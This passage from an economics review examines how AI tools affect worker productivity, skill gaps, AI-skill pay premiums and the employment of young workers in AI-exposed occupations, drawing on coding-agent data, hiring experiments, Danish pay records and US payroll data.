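|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each step because people still have to review the code, fit it together, and decide when it is ready. Suppose a developer spends half the week writing code and half reviewing and testing it. If AI doubles the speed of writing, the same work takes three-quarters of a week, so output rises by a third. Even if writing took no time, output would only double.

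Customers may notice even less. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four online marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the use of new apps in any of them. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. A heavy AI user can therefore look very productive while creating work for the colleagues who check the code.

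Less active developers had larger percentage gains in Demirer and colleagues' data. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. But the least active had averaged only 0.4 commits a week, so they gained about one a week, while the most active had averaged 20.7 and gained about thirteen. The gap between them therefore grew in number of commits, even though it shrank in relative terms. These results aren't evidence about experience, because a less active developer may be an expert with another job.

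Among people in the study who adopted the agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits fell after an initial burst, levelled off, and then rose sharply once Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the later growth came from better models, which late starters also benefit from, and less of it from practice.

Developers may adopt new tools just as they are getting busier, which could account for some of the measured gains. Using the same method, Demirer and colleagues estimated that commits rose by 14% and 23% after developers adopted two non-AI tools.

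### Choosing, instructing and checking

These results may differ from those of the levelling experiments because users had to do different things. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, a new support worker could do well by accepting most of the assistant's suggestions. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to choose among plausible ideas with no easy way to test them beforehand.

Results also depend on whether a tool supplies an answer or carries out an instruction. An answer helps most when the user didn't already know it, so it tends to favour weaker workers. An agent can only do what someone asks of it, and a person who doesn't know what a good program needs will probably leave something out of the request. *Who the Agent Rewards* treats this difference between recommending and acting as the best single predictor of whether novices or experts gain more. The Kenyan experiment doesn't fit that rule,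 since its assistant only gave advice and strong performers still did better.

The entrepreneurs and the agent users both needed to recognise bad output, which can be harder than producing good output with help. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everyone brainstorm equally well, but people whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than experts at carrying out the work.

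Using agents carelessly may also stop people from learning to check them, so a novice could finish many tasks without becoming more skilled. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understood code after working with an agent, and then asked them to extend it on their own. The agent helped them finish the first task, but they understood the code less well and were no better prepared to extend it. Understanding was lowest among people who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically. Most users still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

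Better models could narrow or widen the gap between weak and skilled users. Models will make fewer mistakes, so weak users will have fewer to catch. But people will also give models longer and more ambitious jobs, in which a poor instruction or an unnoticed error does more damage.

Results can also differ because researchers group workers by different measures, such as years of experience, education, general ability or past performance. These measures overlap, but a technology can narrow the gap on one while widening it on another. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, cite evidence that computers increased inequality between people with more and less education but reduced it between people with higher and lower cognitive ability.

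### When workers hand a task to the tool

Benzell and Myers built a model of how the same tool can narrow one gap and widen another. In the model, each worker has a separate skill level for every task in a job, and the tool has a skill level for each task it can do. Workers hand over the tasks the tool does better than they do and keep the rest.

Suppose a job has two tasks, a worker's output is the sum of their scores on both, and the tool can do only the first. Worker A scores 8 on the first task and 2 on the second, and worker B scores 4 and 5.

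| Tool's level at the first task | A's total | B's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1, A ahead |
| 5 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 1, B ahead |
| 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 3, B ahead |

A tool at level 4 is no better than B at the first task, so neither worker gains from it. As the tool improves, B uses it and A doesn't, so B catches up with A and then overtakes. At level 6 the gap is as large as it was at the start, but B is now ahead, which a researcher who measured only the size of the gap would miss. Above level 8 both workers use the tool and gain equally as it improves, and B stays 3 points ahead because B is better at the second task. If the tool did the second task instead, at level 5, A would rise to 13 while B stayed at 9, and the gap would grow from 1 to 4.

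A and B have opposite strengths, which economists call a negative correlation between skills. When the correlation is positive, the same worker tends to be better at both tasks. Benzell and Myers also consider jobs in which doing one task well makes the other more valuable. In the simplest version of their model, output is the square root of the product of the two scores. Suppose worker C scores 9 and 4, worker D scores 4 and 1, and the tool again does only the first task.

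| Tool's level at the first task | C's output | D's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The gap between C and D shrinks while only D benefits. Once the tool is better than C as well, the gap grows again, because C is better at the remaining task. In the 2026 version of the paper, Benzell and Myers describe this fall and later rise in many of the cases they study. An experiment that finds a narrowing gap today may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a much better tool.

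The rise, however, depends on measuring the gap as a difference rather than a ratio. C starts out producing three times as much as D, but from level 9 onwards produces only twice as much, no matter how good the tool becomes. If pay followed output, D would be permanently better off relative to C than at the start, even though the gap in dollars would eventually exceed the original one.

The model may explain why most of the early experiments found levelling. They mainly tested office tasks, and people who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others. Among 1,618 employed Americans, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between scores on the maths and verbal parts of the SAT, a college admissions test. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. If the tools were better than the weakest workers but not the best, the model predicts levelling.

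Within a single firm, skills may be less closely related or even negatively correlated. A firm that hires people of similar overall ability may have some who are excellent analysts but poor with clients, and others who are excellent with clients but poor at analysis. An AI analyst would then help the second group and do little for the first.

Benzell and Myers assume that workers know when the tool is better than they are, and the Kenyan experiment suggests that some don't. In the first example, suppose B wrongly trusts a tool at level 3 with the first task. B's total drops from 9 to 8, and A's lead grows from 1 to 2. Whether B gained or lost would depend on AI skill. But knowing what to hand over to the tool also takes knowledge of the job itself, which an early start with AI doesn't provide.

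### Different jobs at different levels

In the model, as in the experiments, everyone does the same job. Lichtinger objects that in practice juniors' tasks are generally more exposed to AI than seniors' tasks, because juniors' work is more routine and involves more text. If an experiment gives a junior and a senior analyst the same data to clean, the junior may well gain more from AI. But at their firm only the junior cleans data, and an AI agent that does it well might take over much of the junior's job.

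The objection also suggests another reason experienced developers may do well with agents. Many already spend part of their time describing tasks for junior colleagues and reviewing their code. Working with an agent takes much the same skills, which junior developers who have mostly written code to other people's instructions have had less chance to learn.

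## Whether workers who use AI are paid more

The experiments described so far couldn't show whether workers who get more done with AI also gain pay or job security. Estimates of what AI skill adds to pay range from nothing to 62%. The largest come from comparing quite different jobs, and the estimates shrink as researchers compare more similar jobs and people.

### Pay in job advertisements

The 62% comes from *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026), in which the consulting firm PwC analysed more than a billion job advertisements from 27 countries. PwC sorted the advertisements in each of 16 sectors into those that asked for at least one AI skill and those that asked for none, then compared the average salaries offered. Averaged across the sectors, advertisements that asked for AI skills offered 62% more in 2025, up from 57% in the previous year's report. The difference ranged from 16%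 in government to 118% in consumer markets.

PwC's calculation compares workers who have AI skills with others in the same sector, even if their jobs differ. It would compare a law firm's machine-learning engineer with the firm's receptionist, so PwC's example of two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills, doesn't illustrate what it measured. PwC also notes that it didn't adjust for education, experience or location.

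Suppose that a sector employs only clerks, who earn $50,000, and engineers, who earn $100,000, and that AI skill adds nothing to either salary. If 80% of the job advertisements that mention AI are for engineers, the average salary in those advertisements is $90,000. If 10% of the other advertisements are for engineers, the average in that group is $55,000. PwC's method would then produce an AI premium of 64%.

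The figure also leaves out most people who use AI at work. It covers what PwC calls "AI specialist jobs", which made up 11.4% of advertisements in technology, media and telecoms in 2025 and 0.9% in health. An accountant who uses a chatbot every day probably answered an advertisement that didn't mention AI. PwC still tells workers that its research supports the saying about losing your job to someone who knows how to use AI.

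The estimated pay premium for AI skills is smaller when studies compare more similar jobs. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, cite an estimate that advertisements asking for AI skills offer about 20% more pay than those for comparable positions. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, used more than 53 million US advertisements from 2020 to 2024 to compare vacancies in the same detailed occupation, industry, county and year. They also accounted for how many skills each advertisement listed, to separate the effect of a particular skill from that of a long list of requirements. Advertisements asking for skill in using AI tools offered about 4% more pay, and those asking for skill in developing them offered about 9% more. On a $60,000 salary, that is $2,400 and $5,400 a year.

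Even a 4% premium for using AI tools may be too high an estimate. Koll and colleagues counted AI skills among a larger group of new skills, which employers rarely asked for in 2010 and 2011. Job advertisements that listed any new skill offered 4.4% more pay than similar ones that listed none, but only 2.3% more under a stricter comparison. If the premium for using AI tools shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 2%. The premium for new skills was about 6% in managerial and professional jobs and 2% in clerical ones, so people who already earned more had more to gain.

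A firm that asks for ChatGPT skills in a job advertisement may also want a candidate who is stronger in other ways. The pay it offers a new hire also doesn't show whether a current employee who learns to use the tool earns more.

### Workers' own reports, and the pencil premium

*Just 5% of workers have this skill, according to Google* (Fore, 2026) describes a survey of workers by Google and the polling firm Ipsos. It found that 40% of US workers used AI on the job at least casually, and 5% were "AI fluent", meaning they had redesigned or reorganised significant parts of their work with it. Fluent workers were 4.5 times as likely as people in the early stages of using AI to report higher wages, and four times as likely to report a promotion they attributed to their AI skills.

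A ratio of 4.5 could mean that the share of people reporting higher wages went from 2% to 9%, or from 20% to 90%. The ratio also doesn't show how much more they earned. Respondents judged for themselves why they had succeeded. Google sells AI tools and was launching an AI certificate when it shared the results.

The bigger problem is that high pay may lead to AI use. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees. In early 2026, almost 46% of people earning at least $180,000 used AI frequently, compared with about 19% of those earning less than $48,000. Senior leaders were about twice as likely to be frequent users as employees who managed nobody. Reorganising a job around AI takes some authority, so a manager may have become fluent in AI because of a promotion, not the other way round.

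Economists had a similar argument about computers. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), Alan Krueger found that Americans who used a computer at work in the 1980s earned 10% to 15% more than people with similar education and experience who didn't. Employers seemed to be paying for computer skills.

John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tested this conclusion in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997). They found much the same wage premium for computer users in Germany, but the same method also gave large premiums for people who used calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils at work. People who sat down to work also earned more.

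Almost everyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. Pencil users earned more because they tended to have better-paid jobs, and because employers know things about their staff that surveys don't record, such as who is reliable. If the method shows a large return to pencil skills where there can't be one, its similar result for computers isn't good evidence that computer skills raised wages.

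Part of the premium for computer skills may have been real despite the pencil comparison, which also doesn't rule out that computers changed pay in other ways. Autor's history of work describes how computers took over much clerical work and made professionals more productive. That affected the pay of whole occupations, and a clerk couldn't necessarily escape the effect by learning to type. AI could similarly change what many jobs pay without the workers who use it earning more than colleagues who don't.

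### Which applicants recruiters say they would choose

Experiments with invented job applicants avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who has AI skills. In August and September 2025, Stephany and colleagues showed pairs of CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, and asked them to choose one candidate from each pair to interview. The candidates were applying for jobs as office assistants, graphic designers or software engineers. Some listed AI skills that suited the job, such as automated reporting for an office assistant or image generation for a designer.

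AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. They also partly or fully offset the disadvantage of having less education, or of being about 60 and competing with someone about 32. Recruiters who often used AI valued the skills most, while those hiring graphic designers were more sceptical.

Forcing recruiters to choose between two candidates probably exaggerates how much a line about AI would matter in practice. A recruiter who sees almost no difference between the two still has to pick one, so that line can decide the choice. In a real search, the recruiter could interview both or neither. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, funded the study through its AI Economy Institute.

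Certificates from universities or technology companies added little to a candidate's own claim to have AI skills, except among office assistants without a degree. For them, a university certificate raised the chance of an interview by up to 25 percentage points. Most candidates therefore gained their advantage from a few lines that anyone could add to a CV. If every applicant adds them, recruiters can no longer use them to choose between people, and early users lose this advantage even if they are better with AI.

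Fleck, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Prompting Skills*, estimated how much employers would pay for the ability to write instructions for generative AI. People who make hiring decisions at 992 German firms chose between pairs of invented applicants, all with vocational training and five years' experience. The applicants differed in gender, social skills, how well their skills matched the occupation, how well they could prompt AI, and the salary they asked for. Varying the salary lets researchers put a price on each skill. If employers are equally likely to choose a skilled prompter who wants 2% more and an otherwise identical applicant who wants the usual salary, the prompting skill is worth 2% of salary to them.

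That estimate was for high prompting skill. The same employers would pay up to 15% more for high social skills, and up to 14% less if a worker lacked some of the skills of the occupation. Prompting skill raised the chance of getting hired by 4% on average, and by 9% at large firms and at firms that used AI or planned to.

Fleck and colleagues also found that prompting skill did not make up for a gap in occupational skills, although the experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most suggest that it might. They conclude that prompting is becoming an additional requirement instead of a substitute for existing ones. This is discouraging for people who hope AI will help them get a more expert job, because even if the tools make them productive enough, employers might not believe it.

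### What employers did with real applications

The recruiters in these studies didn't have to pay the people they chose or work with them. Two other experiments tested what employers did when they thought they were filling a vacancy, and got opposite results.

Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 CVs in response to job vacancies in the United Kingdom and randomly chose which ones listed advanced AI qualifications. The qualifications had no statistically significant effect on invitations to interview. An experiment of this size could miss an improvement of a few percentage points, but it should have detected an effect as large as the one recruiters reported to Stephany and colleagues.

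The overall result may hide differences between types of job. *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, reports that 16% of marketing CVs with AI qualifications led to an interview offer, compared with 7% of those without. In engineering, the figures were 10% and 4%. These differences became statistically significant only when the researchers counted any positive reply, such as a request for more information. Finance, human resources, IT and logistics showed no significant effect. The post urges caution about the two positive results, because testing more types of job makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

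Firpo and colleagues showed the CVs to more than 700 people with hiring experience to check whether employers had overlooked the qualifications. The participants noticed the qualifications and took them as a sign of stronger technical skills but weaker social skills. If British employers care as much about social skills as the German ones did, even a small doubt about an applicant's social skills could cancel the benefit of knowing about AI.

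*Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (Drydakis, 2024) found a very large benefit from studying AI. Two men and two women who had studied economics at the same English university applied for entry-level business jobs at 1,338 firms. One man and one woman had taken a module on AI in business, while the other two had taken a business module that taught conventional data analysis. Each firm received applications from either both men or both women.

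| Applicant | Firms that offered an interview |
|---|---|
| Man with the AI module | 54% |
| Man without it | 28% |
| Woman with the AI module | 50% |
| Woman without it | 32% |

The applicants with the AI module also got interviews for jobs with higher wages. Drydakis matched the applicants in each pair on grades, age, ethnicity and hobbies, among other things, and a group of managers judged the applications equally good before the experiment. But only four people took part, and the same man and woman always had the AI module. Anything else that employers liked about those two would look like an effect of the module. Firpo and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the AI qualifications to otherwise identical CVs, which makes their result more convincing.

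Both experiments are also old. Firpo and colleagues sent their applications in 2021, and Drydakis's team finished in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability* (Cao, 2026), a similar experiment registered to run from February to August 2026, should give more current results.

### Danish workers' pay before and after ChatGPT

An interview does not guarantee a job. To find out whether AI changes what people earn, researchers need to know who uses it and what those people earned before and after they started using it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has this information for Denmark.

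In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time: teachers, journalists, accountants, office clerks, software developers, and people who work in law, marketing, human resources, financial advice, customer support or IT support. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked these answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. They counted anyone who had used a chatbot for work as an adopter, though most adopters didn't use one every day.

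Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than people of similar age and experience in the same occupation who neither used chatbots nor had an employer that encouraged their use. Users without such encouragement earned about 4% more. A survey of current pay alone would therefore have found a sizable pay premium for AI users.

But these people already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Suppose adopters earned 109 kroner in 2022 for every 100 that non-users earned, and two years later the figures were 114.5 and 105. Adopters would still earn 9% more, but chatbots would have added nothing to the gap. Danish records show roughly this pattern. Humlum and Vestergaard compared the changes in pay using difference-in-differences and found an effect close to zero. Their estimate was precise enough to rule out an average gain or loss of more than 2%.

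Before ChatGPT's release, pay was already rising slightly faster for workers who later adopted chatbots than for those who did not, so Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for this. They repeated the analysis using only differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which depend less on a worker's own ambition, and again found no effect.

The workers' own impressions agreed with the records. When asked whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7% of adopters and 99.5% of non-users said no. Google's survey gives a very different impression. The Danish survey is older and covers another country, but its respondents answered a direct question about the effect, and its results don't depend on a ratio between two groups of unknown size.

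### Daily users

The most committed users could have gained even if the average effect was near zero. About 17% to 30% of the Danes who had tried chatbots at work used them daily, depending on their employer's policy. If daily users had gained 6% and everybody else nothing, the average gain would have been between 1% and 2%, which the main estimate can't rule out.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore looked at heavier users separately. They found no detectable effect on the pay of people who used chatbots daily, people who had started by late 2023, or people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. The 2% limit applies to adopters as a whole, and estimates for smaller groups are usually less precise, so daily users could still have gained modestly. But an hour is about an eighth of a working day. If the people who reported saving that much time really did, and their employers paid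 them for all the extra work they produced, their pay should have risen by far more than 2%.

Chatbots had no significant effect on pay in any of the 11 occupations either. This is less surprising for teachers, whose pay depends on national agreements, than for marketers and software developers, who negotiate individually and reported some of the largest benefits from chatbots. The estimates for individual occupations are imprecise, but they don't suggest that pay rose where employers were freer to raise it.

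### What employers encouraged, and where the time went

Similar Danish employers took different approaches to chatbots. According to their workers, about 43% encouraged their use, 21% allowed it and 6% banned it. Firms' age, size, productivity and other characteristics in the data explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation. As the table shows, these policies made a large difference to chatbot use among otherwise similar workers.

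| Employer's policy | Workers who have used a chatbot for work | Workers who use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, a company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

Use was much lower, at 57%, where employers provided a company chatbot without encouraging workers to use it, and 69% where they offered only training. Where employers provided encouragement, a chatbot and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Even there, users' pay rose no faster than that of comparable workers elsewhere.

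Among adopters, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of these tasks hadn't existed before. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, and the share was about twice as high where employers promoted them. Marketers wrote product descriptions with AI, lawyers drafted rules for using it, and many teachers tried to detect homework it had written, which added to their work without giving schools a reason to pay them more.

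Humlum and Vestergaard discuss several possible reasons why pay didn't rise. Employers may not want to reward workers for using a tool they weren't asked to use, although workers whose employers encouraged them to use it were paid no more. Workers may accept the same pay because AI makes their work easier or more interesting. They may also overestimate how much time they save, as the developers in METR's study did.

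Economic theory suggests that workers with a generally useful skill should be able to get paid for it, because other firms would offer them more. This requires those firms to recognise the skill. A clerk who finishes the accounts an hour early each day has little proof to show a new employer, and the hiring experiments suggest that claiming the skill on a CV has some value to employers but is easy to copy.

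Pay records also don't show how work feels. Makridis found that among Americans who changed employer, frequent AI use was associated with more burnout if the new employer had no clear plan for AI. A clear plan offset most of this. An employer's approach may therefore determine whether heavy users have a better working life, even when it doesn't affect their pay.

### Moves into better-paid occupations

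Humlum and Vestergaard did find one change in the official records. After ChatGPT appeared, adopters became more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation. By December 2024, adopters were working more hours than non-users in their latest occupation, and the difference was about 4% of a full-time job. That is roughly equivalent to four more adopters in every hundred having moved and working there full time. In a more cautious analysis that allows for earlier trends, the difference in 2024 was 1.3% for adopters overall and 4.1% for daily users.

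The people who moved generally went to better-paid occupations in which chatbots were more useful. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Moves were most common into IT support and, to a lesser extent, office work, where newcomers don't need a licence and can often choose their own tools. The pattern did not appear in teaching or accounting, which require years of formal education first. This is what we would expect from Autor's argument if chatbots supply some of the expertise newcomers lack.

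Such moves could matter for careers but barely raise average pay. If an extra 4% of adopters made such a move and each gained 12%, the average adopter's pay would rise by only about 0.5%. Over a decade, however, enough of these moves could create a real gap in pay between users and non-users, as Ana's promotion did in the earlier example.

The evidence that chatbots caused workers to change occupation is weaker than the evidence that pay didn't change. Before ChatGPT, adopters were no more likely than other workers to change occupation, which counts against the idea that they were already more inclined to move. But someone who changed occupation in 2023 for other reasons might have started using a chatbot to learn the new job. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility.

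The 12 points also do not measure what AI added, because the comparison group is other employed people, most of whom presumably stayed in their occupation. People often change occupation because the new job pays more. Isolating the effect of chatbots would require comparing adopters who changed occupation with non-users who made similar changes.

### Job security and young workers

In the Danish data, workers who didn't use chatbots did about as well whether or not their employers encouraged chatbot use. If people who use AI were taking the jobs of those who don't, non-users should have done worse at workplaces where chatbots were common.

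The survey covered only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so this comparison leaves out any non-users who had already lost such a job. Humlum and Vestergaard partly address this by following everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before chatbots arrived, including people who later left. Among people from workplaces that went on to encourage chatbots, hours changed no differently than among similar staff elsewhere. But the records don't show which of these people used AI, so they can't be used to tell whether the non-users lost out.

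Employers that encouraged chatbots didn't cut their total hours either, and changes larger than 2% can be ruled out. Nor did they reduce the share of workers at the start of their careers by more than other employers did. That share did fall across the exposed occupations in Denmark, by about 0.6 percentage points from a starting level of about 8%. The estimates rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Since these were 43% of workplaces, their adoption can explain a fall of at most

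0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points,

or less than a quarter of the total.

AI could still have contributed if some employers, whether or not they had adopted it, stopped hiring juniors because they expected it to do the work later. Comparing workplaces that adopted AI with those that didn't would miss this if both groups cut back equally. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possible explanation, along with a weaker economy.

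### A Danish result from 2024

The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. The survey asked about chatbots, and agents that can finish long tasks came into wide use later. Demirer and colleagues found that the output of early Claude Code users rose sharply following the release of Opus 4.5, almost a year after the Danish records stop. A person who runs several agents may produce so much more that an employer can't ignore it.

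But the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 already did well in experiments. Noy and Zhang's participants finished their writing about 40% faster with an older version of ChatGPT than most of the Danish users had by the end of the Danish study. Those users' pay still didn't change. More powerful tools will probably raise output further, but they don't remove the reasons the first gains didn't raise pay.

Denmark's institutions don't obviously explain the result. Its firms can hire and fire almost as cheaply as American ones, and most workers in the 11 occupations negotiate their pay every year. The survey also found little difference between occupations with national pay agreements and those without. But two years allow only a couple of these negotiations, and someone who started using a chatbot in the summer of 2024 may not have negotiated again before the data ended. The lack of any gain among early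 starters is more informative because they had more time. American firms may also be more willing to reward a few outstanding users heavily, which would have little effect on the average.

In any country, comparing users with non-users also can't show whether AI raised or lowered pay for both groups, only whether one pulled ahead. If chatbots made legal research cheaper, pay might fall equally for legal researchers who use them and those who don't, and the comparison would show no benefit from using a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard see no sign of such a decline in Denmark, where the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings. In the United States, however, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that greater exposure to AI was associated with lower pay across whole occupations.

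## What has happened to jobs and pay in the occupations most exposed to AI

Comparing AI users with non-users misses any change that affects both groups, so economists also compare occupations that AI could affect heavily with those it barely affects. They have found little sign of widespread job loss. But young people in the most exposed occupations have fallen behind their peers in other occupations, and some data suggest that pay in the most exposed occupations has fallen behind too.

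### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups, using the exposure scores from 2023.

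Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment changes varied widely by occupation. The table sets employment in November 2022 at 100.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the three less exposed groups of occupations | 100 | 110 |
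| In the two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 |

The study's headline finding is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment elsewhere (89 rather than 110). The number of young workers in these occupations fell by 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in other occupations, so the finding doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. The gap has widened from 15% in the data up to July 2025.

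Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large fall among them hardly affects the total. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of their decline, and the total number of 22- to 25-year-olds in work fell by only 2%, while employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose by 11%.

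### Fewer openings for newcomers

A firm can shrink by dismissing people or by not replacing those who leave. The translation firm in the earlier example could go from 30 workers to 20 without dismissing anyone, if it waited long enough. Payroll records suggest that employers have mostly relied on the second method. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed across the sample. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so they can't explain the gap. Differences in hiring can explain it, because young people's hiring rates in the two sets of occupations diverged after 2022. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in California with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

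*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used résumés and job advertisements to study hiring within firms, which comparisons of occupations can't show. It found that hiring of junior workers slowed at firms that adopted AI. This conflicts with the Danish finding that workplaces which encouraged chatbot use cut early-career jobs no more than others did. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company under pressure to save money might both buy AI tools and freeze graduate hiring, making it look as if the tools caused the freeze.

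How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand a task to the AI or work on it with the AI. In occupations where the share of handed-over work was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22 to 25 year olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30, and there was no clear difference for people in their early thirties. In occupations where people mostly worked with the AI, young people's employment was no lower, and employment of people in their forties grew slightly faster. This age pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is part of the explanation, because few other causes would produce it. But the usage data come from only one company's product.

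Employers are also changing the tasks in the jobs they still advertise. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used language models to extract the tasks from 9.4 million US job advertisements published between January 2021 and June 2025. From late 2023, the advertised work became less exposed to AI. About half of that decline came from employers advertising fewer of the most exposed kinds of jobs, and about 40% from changes to the tasks within the same kinds of jobs. Employers mainly changed the mix of jobs for senior posts, but changed both the mix and the tasks for junior ones, so a graduate hired now may do different work from one hired in 2022. However, advertisements can change faster than the work does, and they don't show what people ended up doing.

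### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early, descriptive indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. One reason is that exposed and less exposed occupations were already moving apart before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment held up much better in exposed occupations, many of which people could do from home. By mid-2020, the most exposed group had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the pandemic gain, returning the gap to its old level by late 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years and took the gap about 17 points lower.

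A more serious problem is that exposed occupations employ far more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. In the study's main comparison, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In a slightly different set of firms, the same adjustment reduces it from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance.

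Which figure is better depends on why accounting for education changes the result. If the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' schooling and employers noticed, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI competes directly with what people learn at university, accounting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The same divergence appears among occupations that employ few graduates, which is some evidence that education is not the whole explanation.

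National data also show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in ADP's payroll sample grew 13 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the government's American Community Survey, the difference was 2 points, with a plausible range from 5.5 points less to 1 point more. The two sources' results are close in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which explains some of the discrepancy, but ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative of employers. If young people moved to smaller or newer firms that ADP doesn't cover well, the payroll data would exaggerate their losses.

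Other explanations have less support. Rising interest rates should have hurt construction more than office work, and accounting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point difference almost unchanged. Excluding technology firms or accounting for remote work also changes it little. However, another research team using online profiles found that remote work explained much of the pattern.

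Past recessions are another reason for caution about AI's role. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) notes that young people in these occupations suffered similar relative declines around the downturns of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI. It also reports that Tucker, using government records, found a 12.4% decline among 22 to 24 year olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. The evidence as a whole suggests that young people's prospects in exposed occupations have probably worsened, and that AI could account for anything from a small part of the change to most of it.

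### What "no effect" can rule out

Most studies that compare exposed occupations with others, without focusing on young workers, find no clear loss of jobs. Anthropic, for example, reported "limited evidence that AI has affected employment to date". These results don't prove that AI hasn't displaced anyone, because a study with imprecise estimates can miss real job losses.

Meng and Chen calculated how much displacement the estimates could have missed. Surveys suggest that an hour spent using AI saves American workers about 0.36 hours, so an occupation whose workers use it for 10% of their working time would save 3.6% of its hours. If employers turned all of that saving into job cuts, employment would fall by roughly 3.6%. Meng and Chen re-estimated one well-known comparison, by the Budget Lab at Yale University, and found that it could rule out only a fall larger than about 3.9%. The null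 result is therefore compatible both with no displacement and with employers cutting jobs in proportion to the hours saved. A second comparison was even less precise.

These limits depend on several assumptions, including that workers in more exposed occupations spend proportionally more time using AI. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results. But job losses would be easy to miss mainly because American workers were spending only 4% to 6% of their hours using AI, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of all working time. Even if employers had cut jobs to match every hour saved, total employment would have been only about 2% lower.

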